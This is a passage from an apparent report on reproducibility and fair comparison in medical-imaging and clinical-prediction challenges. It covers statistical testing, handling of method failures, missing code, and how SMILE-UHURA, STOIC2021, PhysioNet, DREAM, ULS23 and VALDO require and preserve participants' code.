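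The challenge compared 18 methods, including two baselines, which makes 153 pairs. If the organisers had applied the same test to every pair, even 11 wins out of 11 would have given a corrected p-value of 0.149, so no pair could have differed significantly. With only the eight source-code methods and the two baselines, there are 45 pairs, and the same record gives 0.044, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Leaving out the other eight methods would have made the difference significant without changing any score. With a larger test set of 13 people, a perfect record would have been significant even with all 153 pairs.

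For all the pairs, the organisers used another test, based on each method's rank among all 18. It showed no significant difference in Dice between LSGroup and the baseline that LSGroup had beaten on every person.

### Methods that fail on some cases

Sometimes a method in a comparison gives no result for some patients. If the researchers ignore those patients, they leave out part of the method's performance, often the worst part.

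Maier-Hein and colleagues analysed results from 56 segmentation tasks held in 2015. They found that 25% of the 419 non-winning algorithms could have come first if their teams had submitted only the most plausible results and the organisers had ignored missing cases and ranked by mean Dice. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. These figures assume that teams can recognise their worst results without seeing the correct answers, which is sometimes easy, for example when a program finds no organ at all. For 82% of the tasks in their wider survey, there was no information about how the organisers handled missing results.

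The rankings were fragile even with complete results. When Maier-Hein and colleagues redrew the test cases at random, the original winner stayed first in every redraw in only 21% of the tasks ranked by Dice. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could have won if a single case had been removed, depending on which case it was. A later researcher who cannot obtain or process a few of the original cases may get a different winner for that reason alone.

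Prediction models have the same problem. *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies* (Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an invented example in which method A fails on 20% of the datasets and method B fails on none.

| | All datasets | Datasets where A works |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | No value | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.72 | 0.85 |

A researcher who skips A's failures and averages the remaining results would report 0.85 for A and 0.72 for B. But B is just as accurate as A wherever A works, and it also gives answers where A gives none. B's average is lower because it includes the difficult datasets on which A fails, where B's accuracy must be 0.20 to give an average of 0.72. Comparing the methods only on the datasets where A works makes them look equal, which still hides A's failures.

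Real failures are often concentrated in difficult cases too. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of tools that build prediction models automatically, found that failures depended on dataset properties such as size and class imbalance. Ignoring these failures would have raised the average scores of the tools that failed.

Wünsch and colleagues suggest switching to another method when the first one fails, as a real user would. In their example, using A where it worked and B elsewhere would give an accuracy of 0.72, the same as using B throughout. The drawback is that the score then reflects both methods. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) warns that a method can look worse than a rival just because it fails more often and its replacement is weak. *AMLB* raises the opposite objection, that a strong replacement rewards tools that should have handled the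 failure themselves.

How to score a program that crashes on a case depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing software needs to know how the whole procedure performs, including what happens after a crash. A challenge that ranks programs should score what each program delivers. In segmentation, organisers can give a missing outline a Dice score of 0. Missing outlines are harder to score with distance measures, because many have no worst possible value.

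Silent errors can also distort a comparison. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) describes two in a non-medical benchmark of methods that trace faults in computer systems. A change in a software library made one method, CausalRCA, simply return the columns of the input file in their original order. A duplicated column in some files lowered the accuracy of another method, CIRCA, from 0.672 to 0.432. CausalRCA led CIRCA by 0.184 on the faulty files, but repairing the files removed this lead. Including a broken copy of a rival method can therefore mislead readers more than leaving it out, because they will believe that the researchers tested it fairly.

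### What researchers can do when code is missing

A researcher who wants to compare a new method with a challenge winner that has no public code has five main options.

| Option | Likely bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the winner out | Inflates the claimed gain if the winner is better than every included method | Almost none |
| Quote its published score | In either direction, if the patients, data preparation or scoring differ | Small, apart from checking that the conditions match |
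| Reimplement it | Usually against the winner | Days to months of work, plus computing time |
| Ask the team for the program | Favours methods whose developers reply; the team may send a later version | An e-mail and a wait of unknown length |
| Submit the new method to the original hidden test set | Small, unless the researcher submits many times | Packaging the method; the organisers must keep the test running |

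Excluding methods without code can be a sensible rule for a controlled experiment. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined whether new methods do as well under other researchers' test conditions as in the papers that introduce them. They took two methods for grouping cancer patients by molecular data and two for finding genes whose activity differs between groups, and tested each with the datasets, competitors and measures from the other paper on the same problem. Three of the four did worse.

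To be eligible, a paper needed public code that reproduced its results without errors, and the code had to be in R. Most papers failed the first condition. Some provided only a program for using the method, while others had broken links or missing files. Nießl and colleagues stopped searching once they had two papers for each problem, and described the four as rare positive examples. This rule suited their purpose, since they did not claim to have found the best method. But their results may not apply to papers without code, whose findings could well hold up worse.

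The experiment by Nießl and colleagues includes a small, real example of a method benefiting from the exclusion of others. They left out two competitors of NEMO, a patient-grouping method, because they couldn't run them. In the original paper, one of the two had beaten NEMO on the average number of clinical characteristics linked to the patient groups. Leaving it out improved NEMO's position on that measure, which Nießl and colleagues reported.

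**Quoting the published score** is quick, and it is fair if the new method has been through the same test under the same rules, which is rarely true outside challenges. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Only two shared their analysis code, and one of those was by the reviewers. The two had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.91. The highest AUC in the review was 0.99, from a study that didn't share its code.

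The formula can't give a meaningful inflation figure for these studies. It would give 0.99 − 0.91, or 0.08, for anyone who included only the studies with code, but the studies used different definitions of sepsis and made their predictions at different times, from onset to several hours before it. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some researchers selected their comparison patients to get more balanced groups. An AUC does not depend directly on that share, but it does depend on how hard the selected patients are to tell apart. Moor and colleagues considered the differences too large for a meta-analysis. A table of the published AUCs would have the same problem, even if it included every study.

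A method's results can also differ between papers that use data from the same source. PINSPlus, the other patient-grouping method that Nießl and colleagues tested, found groups with significantly different survival in 25 of the 34 cancer datasets in its own paper. It had succeeded on nine of the ten cancer types that the NEMO paper also used, but on that paper's versions of the data it was among the worst methods at finding groups with different survival. Nießl and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how the two teams prepared the data.

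Copying results from an old benchmark can also leave out newer methods. NEMO's developers took all the competing methods' results from a benchmark they had published earlier and added NEMO's scores. That benchmark included PINS but not its successor, PINSPlus, which did not exist when they ran it.

*Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019), which is about algorithms for analysing networks, recommends reimplementing a competing method whose code is unavailable if the effort is reasonable given the method's importance. Otherwise, it recommends comparing with published results under conditions as close to the original as possible. Reimplementation is less reliable for trained medical models, since even the unusually detailed documents from ROBUST-MIS were not enough to reproduce the original rankings. The guidelines also warn that researchers may unintentionally bias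 a comparison by carefully tuning their own method, which they know best, while leaving competitors on default settings. They should tune every method on one set of data and compare the methods on another.

Researchers who want to claim the state of the art should at least e-mail the winning team, since this takes so little effort. Nießl and colleagues deliberately did not contact any developers, so that their selection would not depend on who was willing to help. That is a good reason in a study of research practice, but a weaker one when the aim is to find the best method. Wünsch and colleagues suggest consulting a method's developers when its correct use is in doubt, and possibly involving them in the study. The developers may then supply an improved version, which makes for a harder test but is no longer the entry that won.

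Submitting the new method to the original test is the best option where possible, because the winner's program does not have to run again. The winner's score is already recorded, and the new method is tested on the same patients with the same scoring program. The SMILE-UHURA portal still accepts submissions and has no planned closing date. The researcher whose new method scored 0.815 could have learned there that TriUNet was ahead, without any of TriUNet's code.

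The comparison still isn't perfectly even. The later researcher has had more time, may have newer tools, and knows what worked for the earlier teams. Researchers who submit repeatedly can also gradually adjust a method to the test set. VIPriors limited the number of submissions for this reason, but Bruintjes and colleagues saw signs that some competitors had got around the limit by registering several accounts.

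If the original test has closed, a researcher should look for a container and then write to the team. If neither works, the published score can go in a separate row, with any differences in test conditions stated next to it. A reimplementation may be worth adding for an important winner. Leaving the winner out is justified only if even its published score would mislead, as in the sepsis studies, and the researcher should then state this in the paper.

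### What an exclusion statement should report

Papers often don't mention exclusions or failures. Wünsch and colleagues cite a review in which only 12 of 85 applicable simulation studies reported how often their methods had failed to reach a solution. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) likewise notes that many benchmark authors do not say how they handled missing results. A short statement would be enough in most cases. It should contain:

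- the list of methods the researchers started from, such as a leaderboard on a given date
- the rule for including a method, and whether they set it before seeing any results
- the name, rank and published score of each excluded method that did better than the best included one
- the reason for each exclusion, such as missing code, missing weights, a licence or a program that crashed
- what the researchers tried, including containers and e-mails to the team
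- the number of cases on which each included method failed, and how they scored those failures
- whether each rerun or rebuilt method reached its original score

A rule set in advance makes it harder to leave out a rival method because it did well. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) includes such a plan, which commits its authors to reporting how often each method fails and discussing the reasons. The plan allows them to change the experiment afterwards if more than 10% of the runs in a setting fail. If how failures are handled could change the ranking of the methods, researchers should publish the results under more than one rule, as *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends.

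In the SMILE-UHURA example, a researcher who kept only methods with source code would have to report that this rule excluded eight of the 16 submissions. The researcher would also name TriUNet as the leader on the open test set, with a Dice score of 0.838, and mention that it has a public container. If LSGroup's code had also been closed, the researcher could still report that the new method, at 0.815, was the best of those tested, but readers could see from TriUNet's score in the same paragraph that the new method was not the state of the art.

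## Challenge rules that require containers, code or retraining

Organisers can keep winning methods usable by requiring teams to submit a working program. Many already ask for a container. A few also ask for the training code and run it themselves, which shows that someone outside the team can retrain the method. Stricter rules place a greater burden on teams and organisers, though little of that burden has been measured.

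### Who trains the model and who runs it

*The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) divides challenges into three types by how much of the work the organisers do.

| Format | Teams submit | Organisers do | Organisers have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type One | Predictions for the test cases | Scoring | A file of predictions |
| Type Two | A program with a trained model, usually in a container | Inference and scoring | A program that can process new cases |
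| Type Three | Code for training and inference | Training, inference and scoring | A program that they have trained and can train again |

Teams that submit predictions need the test images, so they could correct their program's output by hand before submitting it. The ROBUST-MIS organisers chose containers partly to prevent this (*Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*). With a container, the test images can stay with the organisers, and the score must come from the submitted program. The same program can later run on images from other patients, as in the PANDA and mammography studies.

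A container doesn't show how a team trained its model. ROBUST-MIS prohibited training or tuning on other medical data. One team, www, used images from an earlier instrument challenge to check by eye how its method performed on different data. The organisers called this a grey area that might have given the team an advantage. The team won the robustness ranking in the task that Reinke and colleagues later rebuilt. The organisers couldn't use the container to measure how much the extra images had helped.

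If the organisers run the submitted training code, they control which data it uses. Outside data can still enter through pretrained weights, which most such challenges allow.

### STOIC2021 and training on private scans

STOIC2021 asked teams to predict from a CT scan whether a patient with COVID-19 would be intubated or die within a month. The organisers had usable scans from 10,724 patients with suspected COVID-19 and released 2,000 of them. In a qualifying phase, teams trained their models on the public scans and submitted finished algorithms, which the organisers tested on hidden sets of 200 and 800 patients.

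The final used the Type Three format. The organisers set aside 1,000 other patients for testing and trained each finalist's code on the remaining 9,724, which included the 2,000 public scans and both earlier test sets.

Thirty teams submitted a working algorithm in the qualifying phase, and 20 competed for a place in the final. Ten teams accepted an invitation, and eight of them submitted training code. The organisers had given them a complete example and instructions, but only three of the eight programs finished training at the first attempt.

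Helping the other five was difficult because the training data were private. The organisers could send error messages only after checking that they contained no patient information and no clues to the model's performance. They then offered a trial run on the public scans, after which a team could see the full log and the trained model. Three teams accepted, fixed their code and completed the second training round. The organisers checked that these teams had not changed their methods. The other two never produced a successful run.

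These numbers are small, but they suggest that training code often fails on its first run outside the team, even when the team has prepared it for that purpose, and that the faults can usually be fixed. If the organisers had published the eight repositories without running them, readers might have encountered the same errors, and nobody would have been obliged to fix them.

All six successful teams did better on the 1,000 test patients than they had with their qualifying algorithms. A training set almost five times as large probably helped, but most of the teams had also changed their methods.

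| Team | AUC in the final | Training completed | Reported change since the qualifying phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1055 | 0.815 | Second round | None listed |
| simon.j | 0.810 | First round | None |
| Flying Bird | 0.794 | First round | Trained the severity model only on patients with COVID-19; smaller changes to image alterations |
| hal9000 | 0.788 | Second round | Added a second type of network |
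| uaux2 | 0.787 | Second round | Changed how it split the data for its ensemble |
| etro | 0.763 | First round | Trained the severity model only on patients with COVID-19 |

The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.775, so a successful training run on private data did not guarantee a good model. The clearest evidence that the extra scans helped is that simon.j improved and reported no change of method. Boulogne and colleagues say the format "may improve" performance, and the evidence supports little more than that. They could separate the effect of the extra scans from that of changes in method by training the final code on just the 2,000 public scans and testing it on the same 1,000 patients.

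The entry from simon.j also shows that a training run may cover only a small part of a system. The team had already adapted a large image network using 165,000 CT images from about 4,000 patients, and the organisers' run did not repeat that stage. It used the network to turn each scan into a list of numbers, then fitted logistic regressions to those numbers and the patient's age and sex. Another hospital could refit the regressions with little computation, but that would not test whether the network itself could be trained again. Organisers who require training code should therefore ask each team to list which parts the code updates and which it only loads.

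Boulogne and colleagues released the six working codebases. They go too far in considering the format a guarantee that others can reuse the training methods, because the code ran on one type of machine in 2022 and its software will age, as it did for the lung cancer winners. But a reader starts with a program that the organisers trained without the team's help, which is rare.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the final training because 7,724 of the scans are private. Academic groups can apply for access through a collaborative project. Anyone else can train the six methods on the public scans or on their own scans.

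After the event, the organisers reopened the 200-patient test and offered the 800-patient test on request. The final training set included both groups of patients, so the finalists' models were trained on the answers to these tests. A fair comparison on either test would use versions of the models trained only on the public scans.

### The PhysioNet Challenges

PhysioNet, a public archive of heart recordings and other physiological data launched in 1999, holds a challenge every year. Its organisers require training code from every team that wants to be ranked. Clifford, who has led the challenges since 2015, writes in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models* (2026) that this is because most code published online or with papers contains only the trained model, which makes it much less useful. Clifford gives no count to support this impression.

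PhysioNet's *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (2020) introduced the rule that teams must submit both a trained model and the code that trained it. If the organisers could not reproduce the model from the code, the team would receive no rank and no prize. The organisers described this as a first for any public competition. The task was to identify heart abnormalities in 12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), the standard hospital recording, and the organisers supplied 43,101 labelled recordings.

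In total, 217 teams made 1,395 entries, of which 707 were successful. PhysioNet accepted 110 conference abstracts about the entries and officially ranked 41 teams.

The training-code rule probably didn't cause all 688 failures. The challenge opened in February and the organisers began accepting entries under the rule in July, so some of the failures probably came earlier. Failed entries also didn't count towards a team's limit of 15, so teams had little reason to test thoroughly before submitting. The drop from 217 teams to 41 doesn't measure the rule's effect either, because a team also needed an accepted abstract, a four-page paper and a presentation at the conference to be ranked.

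#### The procedure in 2026

The 2026 PhysioNet Challenge asked teams to predict from an overnight sleep recording whether a patient would later be diagnosed with cognitive impairment. *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge* told each team to put its code in a private online repository and share it with the organisers, who built a Docker image from the code and ran it on their own machines or in the cloud.

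According to PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, the organisers then train each entry, score it on a hidden validation set, and send the team a score or an error message. After the last deadline, each team chooses one entry, which the organisers train on the training set and score on the test set. The test set comes from an institution that supplied none of the training recordings.

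The organisers therefore score a model that they made themselves with the submitted code. Readers who later obtain that code know it is the version that won, which they can't be sure of with VesselBoost and the Koala entries in SMILE-UHURA.

Retraining on this scale is a lot of work even with good code. PhysioNet (2026) offered training sets of about 1,100 recordings (200 GB) and 6,600 recordings (1.2 TB), and teams could choose which one the organisers used. An outsider with an ordinary computer could at least try a method on the smaller set.

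#### Checking that the code learns

A team could try to evade the rule by hiding a finished model in its submission and writing a "training" program that just copies it. The program would run without errors and produce a good score. PhysioNet checks for this by changing the training data and training again. The organisers may alter the measurements or labels, remove a diagnostic class, or resize the training set to 15% or 150% of the original. The code must still run, and the resulting model should score differently.

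Suppose an entry has an AUC of 0.80 and the organisers retrain it with randomly shuffled labels. If it learns from those labels, its AUC should fall to near 0.5, little better than guessing. If it still scores 0.80, its performance must come from something other than those labels.

Changing the size of the dataset is a weaker test of learning, because a model that does learn from the training set may reach nearly its full accuracy with much less data, and duplicating every recording might hardly change its score. The 2026 rules nevertheless treat a model that scores almost the same after the change as having failed to learn from the training set. Size changes are better for finding code that crashes when the number of patients is different, a problem another hospital would need to know about.

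Teams may start from pretrained networks as long as their code continues the training on PhysioNet's data. PhysioNet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for the 2025 Challenge* says that they don't have to share the data used to train the original network, but must document it thoroughly. An outsider may therefore be able to retrain only the later stages, as with simon.j in STOIC2021.

#### Licences and publication

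Teams keep ownership of their code. If they don't name a licence, PhysioNet applies the BSD 3-Clause licence, which permits almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. Teams can also choose a licence that restricts commercial use. Such a licence is not open source by the usual definition, but PhysioNet accepts it and hopes that companies will pay teams for the right to use their code.

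Entries with licences that PhysioNet does not regard as open source receive a public score but no official rank. This resembles the exemption for companies discussed earlier, except that the organisers also intend to publish the code. The 2026 rules state that all functional code will become public after the event, but elsewhere they reserve the right to publish code only if it is "submitted open-source code". A company that wanted an independent score without releasing its program would need to clarify which rule applies before entering.

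PhysioNet publishes every entrant's code, which is more useful for later benchmarking than publishing only the winner's. Clifford writes that the top five or so algorithms usually perform very similarly and that the range of methods matters more than the winner. A researcher who finds the winning code too slow or too hard to adapt can use a close competitor's code as the baseline.

#### Computing limits and the hidden test set

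In 2025, each entry could train for up to 72 hours on a machine with 16 virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and an optional NVIDIA T4 graphics card. The program had no network access while it ran, so it could not download models or data. Clifford argues that such limits keep the competition fair for groups with little money and reward ideas over computing power.

PhysioNet does not release its test data, even after a challenge ends. In 2020 the organisers, who were mostly volunteers, offered to run code on the test set later if a publication required it and they had the capacity. Clifford now says that teams that took part can have another run if they send a draft journal article, say where they plan to submit it, and explain how they have changed their code.

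This prevents researchers from tuning a method on the test cases and then claiming to have beaten the winners. It is slower than an open leaderboard, and the organisers may not have time for every request. But because the ranked teams' training code is public, a researcher with a new ECG method can instead set aside some of the public recordings, train the new method and several earlier entries on the rest, and compare them all on the same patients.

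### DREAM, Kaggle and ULS23

DREAM, the biomedical series that included the mammography challenge, often runs teams' containers on its own computers. According to Clifford, only the winners have to open their code. However, DREAM requires everyone who submits model code to license it for public distribution for non-commercial research, and applies the permissive FreeBSD licence if a team names none. The organisers can therefore share a losing team's code but are not obliged to.

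DREAM also uses authorship as an incentive. A rule in one challenge offers authorship to the best teams if they publish their final entry, write-up and code. STOIC2021 made finalists co-authors when they submitted a training codebase. Authorship may work better than money, since far more participants in the 2021 survey cared about authorship than about prizes.

One DREAM challenge, on breast cancer prognosis, required teams to share their source code publicly throughout the competition. The organisers hoped this would encourage collaboration and new ideas, according to FEBS Network's *Can crowd-sourcing help advance open science?* PhysioNet forbids teams to publish their code or describe their methods until the event is over, because it wants independent approaches. Both policies can leave the code open at the end. PhysioNet's seems better for a benchmark, since teams that can see each other's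 code might submit small variations on one leading entry, which would give later researchers fewer distinct methods to compare.

On Kaggle, prize winners' obligations vary by competition. The 2017 lung cancer contest, for example, required them to publish their code. Clifford writes that several teams, particularly high-scoring ones, also publish their entries in some form, often with a description such as a blog post. A Kaggle ranking alone doesn't show that a team had to release anything, so a researcher looking for a winner's code would need to check that competition's rules.

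DrivenData, a similar platform, used a stricter version of the prize rule in a contest for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Winners had to release their solutions under the MIT licence, another permissive licence, and complete a documentation template. Rules tied to prizes don't cover teams that don't win one, and they may not bind a winner who would rather give up the money.

PhysioNet has started working with Kaggle to reach more people and offer larger prizes. Clifford would like to replace prizes with research grants. Three of the ten highest-scoring teams would each receive enough to fund a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher for two years, and would have to return any new code, results and data for later publication. The grants would pay for further work on a method when a team would normally move on, but Clifford does not report a trial of the scheme.

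ULS23, a challenge on outlining many kinds of tumours and other lesions in CT scans, had different rules for the competition and for the leaderboard that stayed open afterwards. De Grauw, Scholten and colleagues (2024) report in *The ULS23 Challenge* that teams in the competition had to make their algorithms available for research on the Grand Challenge platform, where users can upload their own scans. To win, a team also had to publish a short description of its method, but it did not have to publish its source code.

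These requirements ended with the main event on 9 April 2024. Anyone can now submit to the leaderboard without making the algorithm available or explaining how it works. The organisers removed the requirements so that companies could test their products on the same patients as academic groups.

The drawback for method developers is that the best score on the leaderboard may now belong to an algorithm nobody else can run. The leaderboard should mark such an entry as closed, as it should other closed entries.

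### Code that only the organisers see

Challenges that require teams to submit code do not always require them to publish it, though the two requirements are often confused. PhysioNet's private repositories later become public, but other organisers, such as those of the pathology challenge REG2025, use the code only to verify results. A non-medical contest on the platform AIcrowd had the same arrangement. Replying to NotAlphaGo's question, *Could you clarify whether code release is required for this competition?*, the organisers said that teams had to show them reproducible code before claiming a prize but did not have to release it.

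| Challenge | What organisers receive | What the rules make public |
|---|---|---|
| REG2025 | Source code of the five best teams | No code |
| ULS23, main event | Container and method description | Use of the algorithm through a platform, and the description of a winning method |
| ULS23, after the main event | Container | Neither the algorithm nor a description |
| DREAM | Often containers | Winners' code |
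| STOIC2021 final | Training and inference code | The six codebases that trained successfully |
| PhysioNet 2026 | Training and inference code | Functional code, after the event |

Organisers who inspect code privately still have a copy if the team loses its own, but they may not be allowed to share it. DREAM's licence condition deals with this in advance, and other organisers could adopt it with very little effort.

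A delay between submission and publication can ease a team's fear of being overtaken. The DRAGON challenge, on extracting information from clinical reports, requires teams to publish their training resources and method descriptions within six months. Teams can ask for an extension, for example if a journal is still reviewing their paper. The risk is that nobody checks whether they eventually publish. If the organisers already have the code and permission to release it, they can publish it themselves on the agreed date.

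### What the requirements cost

Organisers have counted failed submissions, but most of the other costs rest on estimates or on the organisers' own judgement.

| Cost | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Failed submissions | Counts from STOIC2021, ROBUST-MIS and PhysioNet | Measured, but the counts cover different kinds of failure |
| Organisers' computing | Time limits and hardware for each entry | Maximum known; actual use not reported |
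| Organisers' support work | Accounts of checks, documentation and repeated runs | Described; hours not reported |
| Exclusion of large models | One STOIC2021 finalist that reduced its method | One documented case; otherwise argued |
| Fewer teams | Opinions of organisers | Argued |
| Loss of companies | The reasoning behind the ULS23 rule change | Argued |

In ROBUST-MIS, five participants' first containers failed, even though the organisers ran them only on a small part of the training data. Ten teams eventually submitted valid entries. The organisers let teams resubmit, but had to check by hand that nobody had changed their network's parameters. Such failures take up everyone's time, but finding them is a benefit of the rule, because a program that crashes for the organisers would probably have crashed for later users too.

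STOIC2021 allowed each final training run 120 hours on two powerful graphics cards, or 240 GPU hours, which is ten times what participants in the 2021 survey typically needed for a final model. The eight first-round runs, three trial runs of up to 24 hours and three second-round runs could have used at most about 2,800 GPU hours in total. The actual total was probably much lower, since five of the first-round runs stopped with an error. Amazon Web Services paid for the computing and the prizes.

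PhysioNet trains far more entries, on cheaper hardware. Clifford says a typical challenge has about 100 teams. If each team used all 15 entries and the full 72 hours for each, training alone would take 108,000 machine hours, or more than 12 years on one machine. Real entries must use a small fraction of that, but the calculation shows why organisers need limits. Clifford also says, without giving a figure, that the challenges keep getting more expensive, and worries about the public funding that PhysioNet depends on.

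STOIC2021 trained only the finalists' methods, which limited its costs and allowed each team more computing time, but nobody checked the training code of the teams that failed to qualify. PhysioNet's approach leaves a larger collection of retrainable methods, but they all have to run on a modest machine. A challenge that cannot afford either approach could retrain just the top three or five entries, which would still cover the methods that later researchers are most likely to want.

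Limits on computing and time can keep larger models out of a challenge. One STOIC2021 finalist, the Deakin team, had planned to combine three networks but submitted only one because of these limits. Its training run failed, so the effect of this reduction on its score is unknown. ULS23 gave each algorithm nine minutes to process 100 lesions, or 5.4 seconds per lesion, on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. de Grauw and colleagues acknowledge that the platform could not evaluate more demanding and possibly more accurate models. They also wanted fast programs because a radiologist has to wait for the result.

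A winner under such limits is the best method within them, but a larger model might beat it. Organisers should publish the limits next to the ranking so that later researchers can avoid comparing a new method trained for weeks with a winner limited to 72 hours, or at least report the difference.

The ULS23 organisers thought that requiring containers made their challenge harder to enter, and tried to help with documentation and an information session. The KiTS19 organisers had a similar worry about requiring code. Neither group could measure how many teams a requirement would deter. PhysioNet's 2020 challenge attracted 217 teams despite a strict rule, but some of them may have joined before the rule took effect and left because of it. Two of the ten STOIC2021 finalists never submitted training code, for unknown reasons.

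There is little evidence on how many companies a code requirement would deter. At least one, the Beijing medical technology company Keya Medical, seems to have accepted the strictest format. Several of Boulogne's co-authors worked there, and the order of the names suggests that they were the team Flying Bird, which came third in STOIC2021 and whose training code is now public. Other companies might not do the same, particularly those with a product already on the market.

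ULS23 could provide better evidence of whether a duty to release algorithms keeps companies away. Its test set and scoring stayed the same when that duty ended, so the organisers could compare how many companies entered before and after April 2024. A clear increase would suggest that the duty had deterred some of them, although companies may also prefer a leaderboard without a deadline.

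## Reporting standards and archives that keep methods usable

Later researchers need a record of what each team released and a copy that still runs, so requiring teams to submit their code is not enough to keep it usable. Reporting guidelines can improve the record, but keeping a working copy requires an archive or platform and funding to maintain it.

### The BIAS checklist

Maier-Hein and colleagues wrote the BIAS guideline because papers on earlier challenges covered a median of only 62% of the 53 details that an international group considered relevant. The checklist, also published separately as *BIAS Reporting Guideline* (2020), has 42 items, many with several parts. Organisers note the page of their paper on which each item appears, or write "n/a", and reviewers can then ask for whatever is missing.

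Under item 14, organisers state whether others can obtain the software that scored and ranked the entries, preferably with a link, and "provide information on the accessibility of the participating teams' code". Under other items, they describe each method, including its settings, and give any plans for maintaining the challenge.

A statement that no team released its code would satisfy item 14, which saves readers a search but doesn't give them the code. A link to a repository would also satisfy it, even if the weights were missing, and a reviewer could accept the item without opening the link. The item doesn't distinguish training code from inference code, so "code available" may mean either.

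Challenge organisers fill in forms when they have to. For the 2018 and 2019 MICCAI conferences, the submission system required proposals to include at least 90% of a shorter list of 40 details, and the median proposal included all 40. A web form can check that a field contains text, but somebody has to run the code to check that too.

Since 2020, organisers of accepted MICCAI challenges have also had to register the full challenge design on Zenodo, a public research archive, before the challenge starts. Zenodo gives each design a permanent identifier (a DOI) and keeps earlier versions, so anyone can see whether the organisers changed it. By June 2020, organisers had changed the designs of 8 of that year's 28 challenges, mostly to adjust schedules because of the pandemic.

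Registration makes it hard to quietly drop a promise about code. But organisers register the design before the event, so the registration can't show whether the teams kept the promise. Organisers could add a final version afterwards that lists each team's code, container and licence.

### TRIPOD-Code

*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 10 February 2026) describes a planned code companion to the TRIPOD checklist for clinical prediction models. TRIPOD-Code will apply to studies that develop, update or validate regression or machine learning models that estimate a person's risk from two or more predictors. It should therefore suit papers on many clinical prediction challenge entries, but not papers on algorithms that outline tumours.

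The checklist will mainly cover the code that cleans the data and builds and evaluates the model. Planned topics include software dependencies, licensing, testing and reproducibility. If the data are private, Pollard and colleagues recommend providing a demonstration or synthetic dataset so that others can at least run the code.

TRIPOD-Code will treat sharing a trained model separately from sharing code. TRIPOD+AI already has one item for analysis code and another for the full model, which can be a formula, a file or an online interface. The separation hardly matters for a logistic regression. But the developers of a neural network could report their code perfectly under TRIPOD-Code without releasing any weights, so a reader would have to check both items.

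The work has five stages:

1. A review of how published prediction studies share code.
2. A Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposed items anonymously, see the group's ratings and rate again. Pollard and colleagues plan to invite at least 200 people for up to three rounds, and an item needs 70% agreement to go forward.
3. An online meeting of about 15 further experts and the executive committee, with the same threshold for keeping an item.
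4. Writing the checklist, with changes based on a pilot test.
5. Publicity through journals, conferences and websites.

The review, which was under way in February, is evidently the same group's study of 3,967 articles that appeared in autumn 2026, so the first stage is complete. No checklist seems to have appeared by early December. When it does, it will share the main limit of BIAS, because an author who truthfully reports that nobody has tested the code will still comply.

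### What MICCAI and its challenges require

MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* for 2026 has no rule about teams' code. It encourages organisers to use open data licences or keep their challenges open after the conference, and it still requires registration on Zenodo. An undated copy of the MICCAI proposal form adds that organisers who use the Grand Challenge platform must publish their training data under an open licence and must encourage teams to publish source code, though publication remains optional for the teams.

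Rules on sharing code vary a good deal between challenges. ISLES'26, a stroke challenge, required an open GitHub repository with a permissive licence. Teams without one would lose their place in the MICCAI ranking and in the challenge paper. PENGWIN 2026 requires public source code only from its top three teams. HECKTOR, a challenge on head and neck tumours, strongly encourages teams to share code but doesn't require it. EchoRisk, a 2026 challenge on heart imaging, requires only an inference container.

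The ISLES'26 rule is the strictest of these, but it requires only a repository "for the submitted algorithm", which a team might read as inference code alone. Organisers who want methods that others can retrain should explicitly require the training code.

### Where a method goes after the event

A team or organiser can keep a method in several places, and each preserves something different.

| Place | What it preserves | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
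|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository, such as GitHub | Source code and its history | The hosting company, plus the team's time | The owner can delete, rename or hide it |
| Versioned archive, such as Zenodo | A fixed copy with a DOI | The archive's funders | The software in it still ages |
| Container registry, such as Docker Hub | A program with the software it needs | The registry company or its account holders | Usually no readable training code |
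| Hosted algorithm, such as on Grand Challenge | A program that runs on uploaded scans | Organisers or sponsors, for as long as it runs | It stops when the money does |
| Maintained toolbox | Several methods with one interface | The maintainers, in working time | It depends on a few people |

If a link stops working, a container saved elsewhere is enough to process new scans. If only the code and weights survive, users have to rebuild the software environment first. If nothing survives, later researchers have only the written description to work from.

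A sensible arrangement is to develop the code in an ordinary repository and archive a copy of the submitted version with its weights. The paper should cite the archived copy's DOI, because the repository may later contain a different method.

#### VALDO's containers

VALDO, a 2021 challenge on signs of small-vessel disease in brain MRI, shows that many teams will let organisers publish their containers. All twelve teams had to submit one, and *Where is VALDO?* (Sudre, Van Wijnen and colleagues, 2022) reports that all but one agreed to publication. The organisers put the containers on Docker Hub under a single account. They encouraged teams to publish source code but did not require it.

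Later researchers therefore depend on one account instead of 11 separate groups to keep links working, but a second copy in an archive would be safer.

The organisers also ran each container on one training case and sent the output back to the team, which could submit a corrected container if something was wrong. This check took little effort. The training scans are public for non-commercial use, so organisers who do the same could publish the case and its approved output with the container, which would let any later user test the installation in minutes.

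A public container lets researchers run a method as a baseline even if the method doesn't work well. VALDO's results for lacunes, small cavities that were one of its three targets, were not yet of practical use, but researchers can still run those methods and compare new ones with them.

#### Hosted algorithms

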